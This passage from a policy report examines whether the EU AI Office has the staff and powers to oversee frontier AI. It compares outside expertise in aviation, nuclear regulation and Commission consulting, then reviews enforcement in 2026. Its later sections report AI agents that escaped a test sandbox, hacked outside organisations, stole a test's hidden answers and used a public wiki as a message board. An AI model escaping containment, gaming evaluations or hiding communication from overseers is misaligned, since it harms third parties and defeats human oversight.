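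The Commission argued that the study was largely technical and that BlackRock would keep the project team separate from its investment business. O'Reilly wasn't convinced. The company still had some discretion in summarising its findings, and its general interests could influence the project staff even if they shared no documents with the investment side. The imagined AI test raises the same difficulty, since a "technical" task can include choices that affect policy or enforcement.

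O'Reilly concluded that the Commission should have been more rigorous, but she did not find maladministration, because the Financial Regulation was too vague to help Commission staff. She suggested clearer guidelines and asked the Commission to consider strengthening the law.

Unlike the earlier definition, the 2024 one expressly covers the *risk* that other work will affect a contract. In the BlackRock case, the Ombudsman noted that the Commission could exclude a bidder only for a conflict that was "real and not hypothetical". The new wording should make it easier for officials to act early, but they still have to decide how much risk justifies acting.

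The Commission can also end a contract. According to the European Ombudsman (2023), it terminated a competition law consultancy's study of EU merger policy because people might see the outcome as biased. The Ombudsman was looking into complaints about the contract at the time, so outside pressure may have contributed to the decision.

A similar dispute later arose at the AI Office. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl planned to complain to the Ombudsman about two consultancies hired to support work on the Code of Practice. One, Wavestone, was helping French companies use Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. The other, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The tender had ruled out conflicting interests that might harm performance of the contract.

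O'Reilly distinguished a bidder that wants to build its reputation from one with a financial interest in the market its work may affect. By that test, the consultancies look more like BlackRock than METR does. A firm that earns money by installing Microsoft's AI has a reason to prefer rules that suit Microsoft, although this doesn't show that Wavestone acted on it. METR doesn't sell AI models, but it depends on companies for access, a conflict that O'Reilly didn't have to consider in the BlackRock inquiry.

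### Moving between regulator and industry

Staff can also have conflicts of interest, especially those who join from AI companies or organisations that test their models. Article 61 of the Financial Regulation covers anyone involved in spending EU money. If a contract agent who used to work at FAR.AI had to supervise FAR.AI's contract, they would need to report any risk of a conflict. If the Commission confirmed the conflict, the agent would have to stop all work on the matter.

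Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations requires departing staff to notify the Commission of any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The Commission can forbid the job or attach conditions if it relates to the work they did in their last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's interests. These duties also apply to contract agents.

The European Ombudsman describes how this worked for an official in the competition department. The Commission decided on the official's notification on 1 October 2021, but the official stayed in the department until 14 January 2022. In February 2022 the Commission sent an updated list of cases that might raise a conflict. In November 2025 the Ombudsman found no maladministration in how the Commission handled a senior competition official's move to a law firm and a corporation, according to MLex's *EU Commission handled antitrust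 official's move to law firm properly, Ombudsman rules* (2025). This is probably the same case.

Barring people from a list of cases may work less well for AI than for competition. A competition official can avoid working on a particular merger, but someone who has learned how the AI Office tests models could use that knowledge at any provider. A long ban on joining any provider would protect the tests better, but it would also make the Office's one-year contracts even less attractive.

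Independent experts face no comparable restriction. Uuk wanted to bar them from jobs with providers for 12 months after an evaluation, in case the hope of a job made them lenient, but the Commission left this out of the final regulation. The regulation does place a duty on the outside lawyers and technical experts who inspect the Commission's unredacted files on behalf of a provider accused of breaking the rules. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with that provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation. At a minimum, the Commission should ask the same of the experts who test the model.

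## What happened when other regulators relied on outside expertise?

Other regulators have relied on outsiders in two ways, which carry different risks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing aircraft on the agency's behalf. Nuclear regulators and the European Commission have mostly got help from organisations other than the company under review. The AI Office's contracts resemble the nuclear arrangement, but its dependence on providers' own tests partly resembles the FAA's reliance on Boeing.

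### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight control software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down. The FAA had approved the aircraft in March 2017, nearly five years after Boeing applied.

After the crashes, the FAA asked an international team to examine how it had approved the flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US accident investigation board, led 28 people from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. Their findings appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

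Before the FAA certifies an aircraft, the manufacturer has to show that the design meets each safety requirement, and somebody has to confirm this. US law allows the FAA to delegate that confirmation to qualified private individuals. For the 737 MAX, the FAA kept some requirements for its own engineers and gave the rest to a unit of Boeing employees, who made decisions for the FAA while working for the company that wanted the approval. The FAA's Boeing oversight office, a small part of the agency, had to check compliance with the requirements the FAA had kept and also supervise the Boeing unit.

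Most aviation authorities use delegation because it gives them more experts, and the reviewers thought that even extensive delegation could be safe with proper supervision. But the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals, and too few of its specialists worked on the project. Some engineers in the Boeing office had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the aircraft. The FAA knew so little about MCAS that it couldn't independently assess whether Boeing's plan for certifying the software was adequate. There were also signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

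Part of the problem was that MCAS changed during the project. Boeing designed it for high-speed turns, then adapted it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive. The company didn't consistently update the safety assessments, and the documents it gave the FAA never evaluated MCAS as one complete function. The FAA board that assesses pilots' training needs was also not fully aware of the system after it was removed from the draft manual for flight crews. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the team concluded Boeing did not adequately brief regulators.

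The FAA's own rules made this worse. The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the agency first certified in 1967, and the manufacturer of a new version doesn't have to reassess parts that the changes leave unaffected. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but that it dealt poorly with changes that interact. Boeing also assumed, based on FAA guidance, that pilots would immediately correct the forces MCAS put on the controls. The crews in the two accidents did not react that way. An official who checked only whether Boeing had followed the guidance would have had no reason to object. A specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, might have objected, but the FAA had very few on its certification staff.

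More staff might not have prevented the crashes. The reviewers wrote only that the FAA's lack of resources "may have contributed" to the shortage of specialists on the project. A larger team would still have needed Boeing to explain what it had changed, though an engineer who understood MCAS would have been more likely to ask about the changes.

The reviewers recommended that the FAA employ enough experienced engineers to make any decision it thought it should not delegate. They also wanted it to hire more human factors specialists and make sure people in Boeing's unit could talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

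In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which still let manufacturers' employees act for the FAA but tightened supervision of them. The FAA must now approve the employees a manufacturer selects for this role, and the manufacturer's managers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's input. An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees but had not eliminated them. The employees still depended on Boeing for their pay and careers.

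### How nuclear regulators use outside experts

Many nuclear regulators get help from a technical support organisation, a separate body that keeps specialists available to analyse safety questions. Suppose a power company claims that its reactor's cooling pumps would survive an earthquake. The regulator may ask the support organisation to check the calculations. The regulator still has to specify how strong an earthquake to assume, understand the answer and decide whether the reactor may run.

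A 2018 safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives national regulators non-binding recommendations on using outside expertise. Its main condition is that a regulator may buy advice but should not delegate responsibility for its core functions, such as inspection and enforcement. The regulator should also have some competence of its own in each of those functions, enough to be the "intelligent customer" described in an earlier section.

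For each piece of outside work, the IAEA recommends roughly the following steps:

1. The regulator defines the question, the deadline and the level of expertise it needs, and preferably compares several bids.
2. It checks the expert's competence and looks for conflicts of interest.
3. Its staff supervise the work and review it technically where necessary, without steering the expert towards a particular answer.
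4. It controls any contact between the expert and the company, so that the company doesn't mistake an expert's remark for an official demand.
5. It judges the finished work, decides whether to use it, and keeps a record of the advice and of any disagreements between experts.

The third step can be difficult because a regulator has to supervise its experts closely enough to catch mistakes but leave them free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. The IAEA therefore recommends clear limits on how far a regulator directs the work of a dedicated support organisation.

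The IAEA's guidance on conflicts of interest is stricter than the Commission's general rule for contractors. Under it, the regulator should eliminate actual conflicts and address potential or apparent ones. Possible conflicts include advising a company on the same or a closely related issue, even in another country, and doing joint research with interested parties. One remedy is to separate the people who work for the regulator from those who do similar work for industry. If the regulator can't verify such safeguards, it should seek a second opinion from a different organisation.

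By this standard, METR's work with AI companies is at least a potential conflict of interest. A large institute can put its industry work in a different department from its work for regulators, but a small nonprofit may need the same few specialists for both.

The IAEA recommends that regulators keep enough skill to judge advice by identifying gaps in their staff's competence and filling them through recruitment, training or research. It also recommends that new staff start with limited tasks under supervision, even if they are technically competent, because experience in industry doesn't teach them how to regulate. Finally, it recommends that regulators record what departing staff know, which would be particularly useful for the AI Office because its contract agents can stay for six years at most.

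### Why France brought its experts in-house

France had one of the largest technical support organisations, the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN). According to records of the French National Assembly, IRSN had 1,600 employees, about three times as many as the 500 officials at ASN, the regulator it advised, although some IRSN staff did research or monitored workers' exposure to radiation. IRSN produced 399 pieces of work for ASN in 2024, nearly eight a week, including 179 expert opinions (ASNR, 2025).

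The AI Office has the opposite balance, since its contractors supply roughly half as many people as the safety unit employs. The Office therefore depends less on outsiders than the French regulator did, but it also gets far less help from them.

On 1 January 2025, France merged the two bodies into the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR), which does research, gives expert advice and oversees civil nuclear activities. The stated aim was to prepare for the renewal of the country's nuclear industry. A single body can assign its experts to the most urgent cases without sending requests to another organisation.

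Opponents of the merger feared that the experts would lose their independence. The trade union CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* argues that the people who make a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it. If they do, they may ask for an assessment that supports what they already want, and the public may never learn that the experts disagreed. This drawback of bringing expertise in-house applies equally to the AI Office's own specialists, because a Commission employee cannot publish an opinion the regulator dislikes as easily as a separate institute can.

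Parliament required safeguards, and according to ASNR's *ASN Annual report 2024*, the new authority adopted internal rules in January 2025 that clarify the boundary between expert assessment and decision-making. In December 2025 it set up an ethics committee, partly to advise on staff who move between the authority and the industry. ASNR wants to encourage such moves because specialists are scarce and the moves spread knowledge across the sector, but it also wants its staff to remain impartial. The AI Office has the same dilemma with people who come from AI companies.

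It is too early to tell whether the merger has improved safety. The authority spent much of its first year combining budgets, computer systems and employment terms, and planned to reorganise its main technical departments during 2026. ASNR says foreign regulators will review its work in 2027. IRSN produced hundreds of reports in its last year as a separate body, so the French decision doesn't prove that separate support organisations fail. The merger does show how disruptive such a change can be, even for a country with 2,100 specialists and officials.

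### The Commission's own consultants

The Commission had problems with outside help before it created the AI Office. The European Court of Auditors' *External consultants at the European Commission* (2022) examined its consultancy contracts and found important gaps in the rules, as well as risks of overdependence and conflicts of interest that the Commission did not manage sufficiently.

Between 2017 and 2019 the Commission signed 8,009 contracts for consultancy, studies, evaluations and research, worth €2.7 billion, with 2,769 suppliers, according to the European Court of Auditors. Annual spending on these services rose from €799 million in 2017 to €971 million in 2020. The figures exclude IT services. The auditors interviewed staff in 12 departments and agencies and examined 20 contracts in detail, all from the four departments in that group that had awarded the most.

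The AI Office didn't exist then, and its parent department was not among the ten biggest spenders. More than half of the money came from the budget for foreign policy and aid, so the typical contract was little like testing an AI model. The €9 million tender for AI safety is less than 1% of what the Commission spent on consultants in 2020. But the Commission's departments follow the same procurement rules, and the auditors' criticisms were mostly about those rules and how departments applied them.

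The Commission generally followed its procedures and checked that consultants had delivered work of adequate quality before paying them. But for consultancy and research, which made up almost 80% of the spending, the Commission had no guidance on how much work a department could outsource or what skills it should keep, according to Changeur in *European Commission has a perfectible management of external consultants*. For some recurring tasks, departments hired consultants again without comparing the cost of using their own staff. A department can become dependent on consultants in this way without deciding to, because each contract looks reasonable on its own.

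The ten largest suppliers received about €600 million, or 22% of the total. That is an average of €60 million each, about 60 times the average for all suppliers. The rest went to more than 2,700 other suppliers, so the Commission as a whole hardly depended on these ten. In some departments, however, a few firms dominated the spending.

One contract can help a supplier win the next. François-Roger Cazala, the auditor responsible for the report, said in an interview for The Brussels Times' *EU auditors* that one supplier received €1.1 million to draw up tender documents for a works contract, then won a €3 million contract the following year to supervise the same works. Cazala did not suggest that anyone had broken the rules. The AI Office could have a similar problem when its first contracts end, because a contractor that wrote the risk thresholds, tests and reporting templates will know them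 better than any rival. The Office could reduce this advantage by owning the tests outright and letting other bidders inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

Cazala also said checks for conflicts were "very formal" and relied largely on suppliers' own declarations. The Commission's guidance did not cover conflicts arising from a consultant's other activities or from companies in the same group.

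The auditors were also concerned that departments didn't consistently assess how well consultants had performed and, except for studies and evaluations, didn't share their assessments with each other. A supplier that did poor work for one department could therefore be hired by another. The auditors recommended that departments always consider whether consultants should pass on their knowledge to Commission staff, so that some of the expertise would stay in the institution after the contract ended.

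Brian Gray, who used to run the Commission's internal audit service, was less worried. He told The Brussels Times that the Commission has far too few staff to do all the work consultants do or to maintain the necessary range of skills. He also said some firms win contracts repeatedly because they have specialised in the Commission's complicated procedures, but competition between them can be fierce. His argument is convincing for short, specialised projects, but weaker for work the Commission needs every year, because it could recruit people to do that.

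### What changed after the audit

The European Commission accepted all the auditors' recommendations, with a target date of December 2023. It promised criteria for work that should never be outsourced, regular checks for dependence on particular suppliers, and stronger guidance on conflicts of interest. It also promised that departments would consider knowledge transfer when signing contracts, and said it would look into an optional clause on this. But it denied that the findings justified fundamental reform.

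In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Special Report No 17/2022* (2022), ministers from the member states regretted the gaps but supported the Commission's view on fundamental reform. They encouraged the Commission to avoid overdependence and, where appropriate, widen its pool of experts.

The Commission told the auditors that it had proposed stronger legal provisions on professional conflicts, and the 2024 Financial Regulation now covers the risk of a conflict as well as an actual one. Its other promises are harder to check from outside because most concern internal guidance, which a department can ignore.

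Dividing the AI Office's safety tender into six lots made it easier for small specialist organisations to compete, and the reusable test procedures that the tender requires should help to keep knowledge in the Office. The 2025 dispute over Intellera, the Accenture subsidiary hired to support work on the Code of Practice, is less encouraging because it involved the type of corporate link that the auditors had said the guidance didn't cover. The dispute came more than a year after the deadline for closing that gap, although it doesn't prove that the Commission handled the contract badly.

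### Who should do the testing?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, asked when governments should test risky products themselves and when they should leave the work to private auditors. They compared nine oversight systems, eight in the United States (including those for aviation, medical devices, accounting and cybersecurity at nuclear plants) and one in the EU, for large online platforms. For each, they recorded who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

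They then rated each industry low, medium or high on factors such as potential harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of checking companies' claims and the sensitivity of the information. For things that are hard to measure, they used rough proxies, such as auditors' salaries for the rarity of the necessary skills and the number of news search results for public concern.

Public bodies were more involved where the risks were severe or uncertain, checking was expensive and a few companies dominated the market. Private auditors did more where the risks were familiar and many products needed checking, as with radio devices. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could do more of the routine benchmark tests and audits of company procedures,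 under public supervision.

They also estimated how many staff this would require by scaling the number of people who do comparable work at US public bodies to the size of the American generative AI industry, which was then $25 billion a year.

| Industry | Staff at the US public body | Adjusted to the size of the AI industry | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
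| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Securities | 30 | Fewer than 30 | 0–20% |
| Telecoms devices | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 | 20–40% |
| Accounting | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 | 70–90% |

Stein and colleagues conclude from this that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or US may need hundreds of people, though they acknowledge that the number is very uncertain. The nuclear estimate comes from multiplying 40 people by more than 30, and an industry's revenue is a poor guide to how many models need testing. The $25 billion figure is also two years old. The shares of technical staff are probably more useful, since they don't depend on the adjustment for revenue. In aviation and medical devices, where public bodies examine complex products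 directly, at least 70% of the relevant staff are technical.

The ratings for AI are uncertain too. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. AI could average from 1.7 to 2.86, so it might need less public involvement than aviation or more than nuclear cybersecurity. The case for direct public testing therefore depends on whether the most serious risks from AI are plausible, which the comparison can't establish.

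A bigger limitation is that the study describes who does the work in each industry but not whether the arrangement succeeds. It lists aviation as a field where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. Yet the FAA delegated a high percentage of the approvals for the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees and couldn't independently assess how Boeing planned to certify MCAS. A public body can formally have the final say while the company makes most of the technical judgements.

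### Does the comparison work for AI?

Frontier AI resembles aviation in requiring rare knowledge and having few suppliers. A few companies also dominate both industries, which helps the regulator. The AI Office could closely follow the handful of companies that build frontier models, as aviation authorities can with a small number of manufacturers.

Aviation and nuclear power have much more established technical standards than frontier AI. Engineers in those fields have spent decades agreeing on how to test a component and how much safety margin it needs. A nuclear support organisation can often check a calculation against an accepted method, whereas the AI Office's contractors have to invent much of the method themselves. Stein and colleagues consider it safe to let companies choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised, and frontier AI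 meets neither condition. But even with established standards, the 737 MAX reviewers warned, a complex aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

AI models also change much faster than aircraft. Boeing's safety documents fell behind the design during a project that lasted almost five years, whereas an AI company can replace or retrain a model within months. A particular risk is that a company will present a new model as a small update and reuse old test results, as Boeing reused assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration. Officials should ask what has changed and whether the changes interact, even if each one seems minor.

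Another difference is that an airliner can't carry passengers until an authority has certified it, whereas a frontier model doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. The Office can therefore choose which models to investigate, but millions of people may be using a model by the time the Office finds a problem with it.

The most reassuring difference is that the Commission pays the AI Office's contractors to judge other companies' models, whereas Boeing's employees judged their own employer's aircraft. An evaluator that wants another contract from the regulator has a reason to do careful work, while one that a company selects has a reason to be lenient. A contractor may still depend on companies for access, or exaggerate a risk to win more funding, but these conflicts are weaker than those of approving an employer's product.

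Some arrangements in the AI Act are closer to Boeing's. Providers test their own models and decide how to present the results. Unlike Boeing employees working under FAA delegation, a provider's employees can't approve a model in the regulator's name, but the practical result may be similar if Commission officials can't challenge the provider's evidence. The accredited bodies that will check some high-risk AI systems before sale are independent of the provider, but the provider pays them, which gives them a financial incentive to satisfy it.

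The 737 MAX reviewers wanted the FAA to be able to take back any decision without being held up by a shortage of experienced engineers. The AI Office likewise needs people ready to run or supervise an evaluation under Article 92 whenever a provider's own tests aren't convincing. If it has to accept those tests because nobody is available to repeat them, hiring independent contractors will have given it little protection from the FAA's mistake.

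## What has the AI Office managed to do since August 2026?

By early December 2026, the AI Office had used only the mildest of its formal powers, the request for information. It had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies and was reviewing the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The Commission had not announced any model evaluation, corrective measure or fine.

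### Waiting for Mythos

In April 2026, before the Office had any formal powers, Anthropic offered about 40 large technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at attacking and defending computer systems. The companies were all American, according to an Agence France-Presse report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. Anthropic briefed EU regulators, but officials at a briefing hear the company's account of a model and don't get to test it.

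Before its powers began in August, the Commission could ask for access to AI models but couldn't require it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic turned down a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI agreed to give the Commission access to a new model. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began.

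At the end of May, Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and ask for access, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The technology news site The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed in June, after months of EU requests.

The only publicly known offer of access was to ENISA. By 10 September the agency was testing both the newer Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). It is unclear whether the AI Office's own staff have tested either model. ENISA's main job is to help Europe defend its computer systems, so it needs to know what an attacker could do with a model. The AI Office also needs to know whether the provider's tests and safeguards are good enough. ENISA's results could help with that, but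 only if the agency shares them.

Answering a parliamentary question about technical capacity, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave the Office's staff numbers but also described its legal powers. Pisonero Hernández reports her saying that from August, requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory".

### Two break-ins in July

Shortly before the Office's powers began, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a cybersecurity test. Instead of solving the problem it was given, the agent used a previously unknown vulnerability in the test environment to reach the internet, and over five days it broke into several outside computers to get into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Next Web reports that two OpenAI models were involved and that they stole the test's hidden answers.

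According to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), Anthropic said on 31 July that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Anthropic said the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company it had hired to help with the tests. The AI Office also pays outside organisations to build tests for AI agents, so one of its contractors could make the same mistake.

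That day, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Office's enforcement powers took effect two days later.

### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Virkkunen described them two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions covered three subjects:

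- how companies protect their models and infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

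Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Noticing a missing summary or an unanswered question takes little technical skill, so the number of copyright requests is weak evidence of the Office's ability to assess dangerous models.

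The safety questions are better evidence, because someone who asks how much access outside evaluators get probably knows that a test through a restricted interface can miss some of a model's abilities. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes that the "Simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He thinks the Office "has done its homework", and his praise is useful because he has to help companies answer.

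But the Commission hasn't published the questions, and the subjects Virkkunen listed are mostly about companies' procedures, which a company can describe without showing that they work. Little is public about how the Office judges the answers.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received requests in August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models did, but that the Office left out others because it was already in close dialogue with them. Informal dialogue saves both sides time, but the AI Act's fines for misleading answers apply to formal requests, so a company probably risks less by being vague in conversation.

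According to Euractiv, even the formal requests the Commission has sent don't carry an immediate risk of a fine. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one either.

### More incidents in September

On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki called DseWiki as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but Regnier wouldn't say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen cites reporting by The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it.

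Researchers then revealed on 11 September that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Office may have known about the attack before the public learned of it some four months later, but the case shows how much the Office depends on companies to report incidents or on outsiders to discover them.

The same day, Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Speaking earlier about the wiki incident, he had said the EU had seen "many losses of control recently", according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*.

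### What the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents about the July break-ins. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The German news agency dpa-AFX reported the requests in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) on 9 October, ten weeks after Anthropic's disclosure.

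A Commission spokesperson later said the Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Incidents are fairly easy to count if the company has good records, but judging whether a model has become too hard to monitor is much more difficult. Researchers at the companies themselves are still working on it.

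The Office also turned to its scientific panel. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that helps to improve AI, according to the European Commission. The experts warned that leading companies' security and safety practices were inadequate and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The Office can therefore get expert advice quickly in a crisis, but it still needs the companies' records of what their agents did.

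### Does the Act cover testing before release?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service.

An anonymous Commission official replied that the Office would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the rules apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The Hugging Face break-in affected customers in the EU.

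Scannell's reading of the exemption seems better, because the exemption depends on whether a model is on the market, not on whether its actions affect the market. Article 2 excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and neither company planned to test its models on unsuspecting organisations.

The Commission has a stronger argument if a company later sells the model that escaped. The provider is then required to have assessed the model's systemic risks, and it could hardly do that properly if it ignored a break-in during its own tests. The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

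To make this argument, the Office would have to establish which version of the model escaped, whether the company later released that version in the EU, and what information the risk assessment contained about the escape. Lawyers can't answer these questions without technical help. For example, if the company sold a retrained version, someone would have to judge whether the evidence from the old version still applied.

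### No evaluation or fine so far

The table shows the publicly known use of each formal power by early December.

| Power | Publicly known use |
|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Safety and copyright requests in August, then requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | None announced |
| Corrective measure (Article 93) | None announced, though Regnier mentioned recalls |
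| Fine (Article 101) | None announced |

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies.

Staff and contractors working for the Office may have tested these models even though there has been no formal evaluation, because they can test a released model through an ordinary paid account. They need Article 92 to get something a customer can't, such as a model's weights or a version without safeguards.

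### The critics and the Commission's answers

Axel Voss, who belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, had already criticised the Office's staffing. After the break-ins, he said that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-changing technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

On 27 September, the New York Times published an article based on more than 20 interviews. According to Uuk's summary, it described the AI Act as a former blueprint that had become a cautionary tale. It said fears about competitiveness had slowed the law's implementation, and shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. It also noted that the Hugging Face break-in fell into a legal grey area because of the exemption for testing.

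In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, which the EU needs to be able to verify.

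That last criticism is the most important one for the Office's capacity, because a request for information only produces more statements from the company.

The Commission has mostly defended the law. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper. Neither statement addresses the complaint about staff. The Commission plans to address that by recruiting, but the new staff won't start until 2027.

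### What is slowing enforcement down?

AI can change a lot in four months, but EU enforcement usually takes longer than that. There are several plausible explanations for the AI Office's pace, and the evidence for them differs.

A lack of legal powers best explains the delay over Mythos. The Commission wanted access in the spring but could not compel Anthropic to provide it. This explanation has been weaker since August, because the Commission can now demand access to models on the EU market. The exemption for testing is still an obstacle in the two cases the Office cares about most, and it gives officials a good reason to gather more evidence before they start proceedings they might lose in court.

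The events since August are consistent with the Commission deliberately escalating in steps. It said in advance that it preferred dialogue, then asked for documents, found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Article 92 generally requires the Office to request information before evaluating a model, but not when it is investigating systemic risk, so the law doesn't fully explain why the Office hasn't announced an evaluation of either company's models.

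The shortage of specialists is harder to prove from the outside. The safety unit is small, and the New York Times reported that the Office was still building the expertise it needs. But the Office sent out detailed questions three weeks after its powers began, which suggests that it had enough expertise to start. Nobody has publicly identified a step that was delayed for lack of a specialist. The shortage would probably matter more later, when staff have to check technical answers from two companies, run tests and keep monitoring the other companies.

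The AI Office's small staff could also be one reason it has started with dialogue. A small team has to choose its cases carefully, and talking to a company takes far fewer resources than an evaluation. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the office prefers dialogue or lacks the capacity for anything else.

The evidence of political caution is good, but most of it concerns new rules rather than these investigations. The New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to step up regulation, because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm. The EU had already postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Next Web reported that Donald Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar reaction.

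The Commission fined Google despite that risk, and Virkkunen has argued with Washington in public. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that, at a summit where American officials opposed such rules, she said the United States was getting similar protections through its courts and state laws. The Bloomberg report about formal investigations came a month after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress. The Commission may have been waiting for the elections, but it may equally have needed those weeks to read the companies' replies.

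The public record therefore most directly supports the order of the enforcement steps and legal uncertainty as explanations for the AI Office's activity in the autumn. Staff shortages could plausibly have contributed too. Formal investigations would make these causes easier to tell apart. If the Commission has opened a case and read the replies, and months then pass without anyone testing the models, the order of the steps will no longer be a good explanation.

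## Have other bodies that test frontier AI kept up?

Some have kept up when companies have given them access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the nonprofit METR have both found problems that developers had missed or understated, but the US government's testing center has little money and no permanent leader. None of the three can legally force a company to cooperate, as the AI Office can.

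"Keeping up" could mean at least four things:

- repeating a developer's measurements and getting similar results
- finding faults the developer missed
- finishing before a model's release, when the developer can still easily change it
- having access and computing power comparable to those of the developer's own testers

Repeating measurements and finding faults mostly take skill. When testers can examine a model and how much access they get depend largely on the developer, while their computing power depends largely on money. A public body may find nothing wrong with a model because its staff lack skill or because the developer showed them too little.

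### How the UK institute grew

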